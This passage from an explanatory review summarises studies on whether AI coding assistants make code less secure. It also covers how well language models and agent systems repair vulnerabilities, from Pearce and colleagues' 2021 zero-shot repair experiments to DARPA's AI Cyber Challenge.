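The remaining disagreement probably comes mostly from the tasks. Encrypting a message safely depends on a few choices, such as which library to use. The assistant often suggested poor ones, and people who had it may have been less likely to search the web, where others found better methods. The shopping list requires dozens of small checks, and students forgot many of them with or without help, so the assistant had less room to make the code worse. The measures also matter, because a pass-or-fail count treats a function with one serious mistake the same as a function with three. The Stanford study used a more capable Codex model than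 *Lost at C* did, so a weak model does not explain its result.

### Later studies

In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023) had 25 people, nearly all students, solve one problem in C with Copilot and another without it. On the easier problem, a sign-in function, the median security score was 81.8 out of 100 with or without Copilot. On the harder one, it was 54.2 with Copilot and 41.7 without, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant.

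In the largest experiment, reported in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), Jost, Horstmann and colleagues hired 159 developers through a freelancing site to write part of a web application in Python. A third used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third the paid version. Among those whose programs worked, the average security scores were 1.81, 2.07 and 2.26 out of 5. Both Gemini groups scored higher than the group without AI, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

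People with Gemini did better than those without AI on the kinds of task that had gone badly at Stanford. In the group without AI, 40% stored passwords insecurely, compared with 17% of those with the free version and 20% of those with the paid one. The rate of SQL injection vulnerabilities was 21% without AI, 7% with the free version and 14% with the paid one. Newer models may explain the improvement, although the researchers had also told everyone to pay attention to security. The assistant hardly helped with cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send commands to another site. Between 93% and 96% of the programs in every group were vulnerable to it. More experienced programmers wrote more secure code, and several said they checked Gemini's answers against what they already knew.

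In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) studied 44 professional developers, who each used Copilot with OpenAI's GPT-4o for one of two Java tasks. For the harder task, connecting a program to a user's Gmail account, 20 of 22 people with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of 22 without it. No program for either task was fully secure. Because every program failed this demanding standard, the result is little evidence of whether Copilot made the code more or less secure.

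The study gives clearer evidence about how vigilant the developers were. They knew that the researchers would judge their code's security, yet only two deliberately raised security with Copilot, and most believed that their code was secure. When the researchers later asked Copilot to review the code and improve its security, it fixed 13 of the 14 programs that could use an outdated form of encryption. It fixed only 42% of the programs that failed to check that they were connecting to the right server, and it never mentioned some of the weaknesses in the Gmail task.

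Long experience may not be enough by itself to do security-related tasks well with an AI assistant. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), 15 professional engineers did such tasks, and their years of experience did not reliably predict how well they did. With so few people, this is weak evidence against the finding of the much larger Gemini study.

These controlled experiments tested tools that suggest code or answer questions, so they offer little guidance on agents that carry out whole tasks. *SWE-chat* (2026) examines records of real work with coding agents. Code changes that people left almost entirely to an agent introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of changes that people wrote alone, and 3.2 times the rate of changes that people and agents wrote together. Shared work thus introduced vulnerabilities at about 1.2 times the rate of human work, which is fairly close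 to the result of *Lost at C*. But the developers weren't randomly assigned, so they may have left different kinds of work to the agents, and the researchers counted only vulnerabilities that an automatic scanner could detect.

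## Whether language models can repair vulnerable code

A tool that repairs vulnerable code would be useful whether a person or an assistant wrote the code. In *Examining Zero-Shot Vulnerability Repair with Large Language Models*, Pearce, Tan and colleagues (2021) tested whether general language models could do this "zero-shot", meaning without any training for repair. The Copilot test had shown that the text in a prompt affects how safe the model's code is, so the team hoped that a well-chosen prompt would lead a model to write a safe version of faulty code.

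### How the repair test worked

For each vulnerable program, the procedure was:

1. A security tool reports the bug's type and location.
2. A script combines the report with the surrounding code into a prompt that ends where the new code should begin.
3. The model continues the prompt, and the script inserts the result into the original program.
4. The researchers compile the program, test whether it still does its job, and check whether the bug is gone.

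They tried seven models. Three were OpenAI's Codex models (code-cushman-001, code-davinci-001 and code-davinci-002), and two came from AI21 (j1-large and j1-jumbo). The other two, PolyCoder and gpt2-csrc, were small enough to run on a high-end home graphics card, though in a 2023 talk Pearce counted only gpt2-csrc as local. The team had trained gpt2-csrc on C and C++ code from 10,000 popular packages for Debian, a version of Linux. They left out Copilot because it worked only inside code editors, so they could not send it thousands of automatic requests.

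The team wrote five prompt templates. Programmers who fix a bug often leave the old code in a comment, text that the computer ignores. The two longest templates imitated this habit. They put the faulty code under the word "BUG" and placed the word "FIXED" just before the point where the model began writing. The percentages below show the share of compiling patches that both worked and removed the bug.

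| What the prompt contained | Hand-written bugs | Real bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code deleted, no explanation | 40% | 16% |
| Faulty code deleted, comment "bugfix: fixed [error name]" | 37% | 24% |
| Faulty code deleted, comment "fixed [error name] bug" | 39% | 22% |
| Faulty code kept in a comment, with the error's name | 49% | 13% |
| The same, plus the tool's error message | 52% | not tried |

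Showing a model the faulty code helped when that code held information found nowhere else in the file. One hand-written program greets a visitor by name but is open to cross-site scripting. With the faulty code deleted, none of code-davinci-002's 50 patches succeeded, because nothing left in the file indicated that the greeting needed paragraph tags. With the faulty code and the error message included, 44 of 50 succeeded. But on a program that redirects visitors to another page, the same model succeeded 43 times out of 50 with the faulty code deleted and only 4 times with it included.

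### Small programs

The easier tests used two sets of short programs. Codex had written the 117 programs in the first set. Of these, 95 were C programs that set aside too little memory for a number written out as text, and 22 were Python programs vulnerable to SQL injection. Codex models then produced 58,500 patches for them, of which 3,688 worked. The researchers wrote the second set, which had seven programs of at most 49 lines. All seven models attempted these, and 2,796 of their 10,000 patches worked. Together, the models repaired every program in both sets at least once.

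Succeeding at least once is a generous standard. Of the patches that compiled, only 2% worked for the C programs and 30% for the SQL programs. Codex did better when it wrote the SQL function from scratch. In that test, 468 of 500 attempts both worked and were safe. Showing it a faulty version, even one labelled as a bug, seems to have made it more likely to write another faulty one.

### Twelve bugs from real projects

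For a more realistic test, the team took 12 historical vulnerabilities from the widely used C libraries libtiff and libjpeg-turbo, which handle images, and libxml2, which reads XML files. They chose bugs that the original developers had fixed within a single file, and they gave the models the location of each fix, so the models did not have to find where to make the repair.

A patch had to meet two conditions. First, when the researchers ran the patched program on the input that had triggered the original bug, a sanitizer had to report no errors. A sanitizer is a tool that adds checks to a program so that it stops and reports an error when it misuses memory or does certain kinds of faulty arithmetic. The patched program also had to pass the project's regression tests, which developers write to make sure that a change doesn't break existing features.

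Six of the models, excluding j1-jumbo, made 19,600 attempts. About a third compiled, and 982, or 5%, passed both checks. These repaired 8 of the 12 bugs. A bug counted as repaired if even one patch passed, and the models made about 1,600 attempts at each. ExtractFix, a program built for repair, had fixed 10 of the same 12, but the models fixed one that it could not.

The models did best when they had to delete something or make a small change. Of the four bugs they never fixed, two needed new code that depended on the rest of the program, and a third required removing 10 lines and adding 14. The fourth had a short fix, but it involved subtle changes to nested loops.

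The researchers could not read all 982 patches, so for each bug they read each model's highest-confidence passing patch. They judged only 14 of these 38 patches reasonable or as good as the developers' own fix. For two of the eight "repaired" bugs, none of the patches they read was acceptable, which left 6 of 12 bugs convincingly repaired, the figure Pearce gave in his 2023 talk.

### The wrong variable in tiffcrop.c

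One of the 12 bugs was in tiffcrop.c, the part of libtiff that crops images. The file has 9,102 lines, and the mistake is on line 994. None of the models could take in that much text. The most any of them could handle was 4,096 tokens, or roughly 16,000 characters, including the answer.

The team therefore used a script to shorten the file. It kept the list of named constants at the top and the code from the start of the function containing the bug up to the faulty line, then added the comment with the old code. If the prompt was still too long, the script cut lines from the top. This left about 120 lines.

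An image can store its colours in separate layers, and this function reads them one at a time into a fixed-length row of slots. The loop counts the layers with a variable called s and stops when it reaches the number that the image file declares. A malicious file can declare more layers than there are slots, which makes the program write past the end of the row. The developers fixed this by adding one condition: s must also stay below the constant MAX_SAMPLES. Code-davinci-001 and PolyCoder both produced equivalent fixes.

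In the patches printed in *Examining Zero-Shot Vulnerability Repair*, code-cushman-001 added the same limit but applied it to a different variable. Its loop counts with a variable called "sample", while the line that reads the image still uses s, which the loop no longer changes. The program can't run past the last slot, so the crash disappears, but it also no longer reads the layers in turn and can't process these images properly. The patch passed every test, as did one from gpt2-csrc that removed the loop altogether.

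Both checks have gaps that explain this. The sanitizer check shows that one input no longer causes an error, but another input might still trigger the same bug. Regression tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, and evidently nobody had tested this kind of image thoroughly enough. The problem predates language models. Pearce and colleagues cite a re-examination of GenProg, a repair program whose makers had claimed 55 fixes. Only two were correct under stricter testing. Pearce's team recommended fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs to look for further failures. Fuzzing makes a missed bug less likely, but it can't prove that none remains.

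The models may also have memorized some of the fixes. The team could search the training data of their own model, and they found the correct tiffcrop.c fix in it. They suspected that the commercial models had benefited in the same way, since the fixes for all 12 bugs had been public for years.

### Cautious optimism

The paper concludes that the technology was "not yet enough for the approach to deliver real value" in a repair system. It also calls the models' performance remarkable, given that nobody had trained them for repair and they saw only a fragment of each file. In his 2023 talk, Pearce likewise said the models "performed remarkably well", adding "this is zero-shot!", but he warned on the same slide that "success" does not mean fixed. He was impressed by what general models could do but did not think developers could rely on them. He ended the talk by asking whether researchers could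 improve the models' ability to find and fix bugs.

Pearce pursued the question in hardware, where repair is more urgent because nobody can patch a circuit once the chip is made. In *Fixing Hardware Security Bugs with Large Language Models* (Ahmad, Thakur and colleagues, 2023), he and his co-authors tested the three Codex models and an open model, CodeGen, on ten security bugs in Verilog. In one, a circuit updates a protected register before it checks the user's identity, and the repair is to swap the two steps. The team simulated each repaired circuit to see whether it worked, and used further simulation or static analysis to see whether it was secure.

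Of 20,000 attempted repairs, 6,376 (32%) were correct. Each Codex model fixed all ten bugs at least once, while CodeGen fixed seven. With the best settings, code-davinci-001 got 71% right, but its prompts then described the fix in near-code, such as "Assign 0 to register when reset is low". That is a good result for an engineer who already knows what is wrong and wants help writing the correction, but weaker evidence that a model could work out the correction alone. In this study too, the models were given the location of each bug.

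### Repair in 2025 and 2026

Newer systems handle much more of the repair process. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* tested whether three commercial models could both find and fix the vulnerabilities in snippets from developers' conversations with ChatGPT. In *EviRepair*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a team of agents that repair bugs in whole projects. The US defence research agency DARPA ran a two-year contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, in which systems had to find and patch vulnerabilities with no human help. It announced the final results in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

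| Study | Models | Bugs | Repaired | How judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues, real bugs | Six early models | 12 | 8, or 6 after inspection | One triggering input and the project's tests, then reading the top patches |
| *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* | GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | 56 | 75%, 79%, 77% | Reading the code and scanning it again |
| Shi and colleagues, PatchEval | DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, GLM-5.2, Qwen3.8-27B | 230 | 89%, 73%, 75% | Hidden tests |
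| Shi and colleagues, SEC-bench | The same three | 300 | 96%, 94%, 89% | Hidden tests |
| DARPA | Each team's own choice, with credits from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | 63 | 68%, by at least one of seven teams | Triggering inputs from all teams, and checks that the program still worked |

The tasks differ too much for a ranking, and the researchers couldn't always run the repaired ChatGPT snippets. For the three commercial models, finding the problem seems to have been harder than fixing it. GPT-5 detected 44 of the 56 vulnerabilities and repaired 44. In an earlier round, in October 2024, GPT-4o managed only about 50%. The models also raised false alarms, in one case reporting several possible weaknesses in a harmless line that logged a message.

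EviRepair divides the work among agents. Three separately investigate how an attacker could reach the flaw, how to reproduce it, and which inputs a patch must block or still accept. A reviewer checks that their findings agree, partly by running the reproduction again. Another agent then writes the patch, and a second reviewer judges it without seeing the writer's reasoning. With GLM-5.2, this arrangement repaired 73% of the PatchEval bugs, while a single agent doing everything repaired 61%. The division mattered less with the strongest model, DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, which repaired 88% in an ordinary coding tool called OpenCode and 89% in EviRepair.

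In DARPA's final, the teams' systems found 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted and patched 43. DARPA says that 68% of the vulnerabilities found were patched, but 43 is 68% of those planted and 80% of those found. These totals combine seven teams' results. The winning system produced 31 correct patches, about half the number planted, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the team's own report. The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. They also found 18 real vulnerabilities that the organisers had not planted, and produced patches for 11.

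### Which of the 2021 limits remain

Short context is less of an obstacle than it was, because agents can search a project and open whatever they need instead of relying on a file cut down to 120 lines by rule. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the seven finalists' systems in *SoK* and report that all of them did this. The contest's projects ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines. The systems also had to locate the bugs themselves, which Pearce's team had done for their models.

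Repairs across several files are still difficult. EviRepair does well on fixes in one or two files, but it solved none of the PatchEval bugs that needed changes to four or more. The evidence is thin, because only seven of the 230 bugs needed changes to three or more files. That low number also suggests that the single-file limit excluded fewer vulnerabilities than one might expect. Pearce's team had cited earlier research showing that security fixes tend to be small and local.

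PatchEval uses publicly known vulnerabilities, so a model may still be reproducing an official fix from its training data, even though Shi and colleagues cut off internet access. DARPA's organisers avoided most of this problem by planting new bugs, so their lower percentage is better evidence of performance on unfamiliar code.

Testing has improved, but it still can't establish whether a repair is correct. Shi and colleagues caution that passing their hidden tests does not guarantee that a vulnerability is gone. In the final of DARPA's contest, a patch had to withstand the triggering inputs that every team had found. Two teams also ran short fuzzing sessions on their patched programs, and three used a language model to judge whether a patch fixed the underlying cause. For most teams, more than 75% of submitted patches were accurate, but the figures for two teams were 32% and 23%, mostly because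 of bursts of bad submissions on a few tasks. The winning team had patches that looked right for 42 of the planted vulnerabilities, but only 31 of its patches were correct. The organisers did not release their detailed inspection results, so the team could not tell which patches had earned points.
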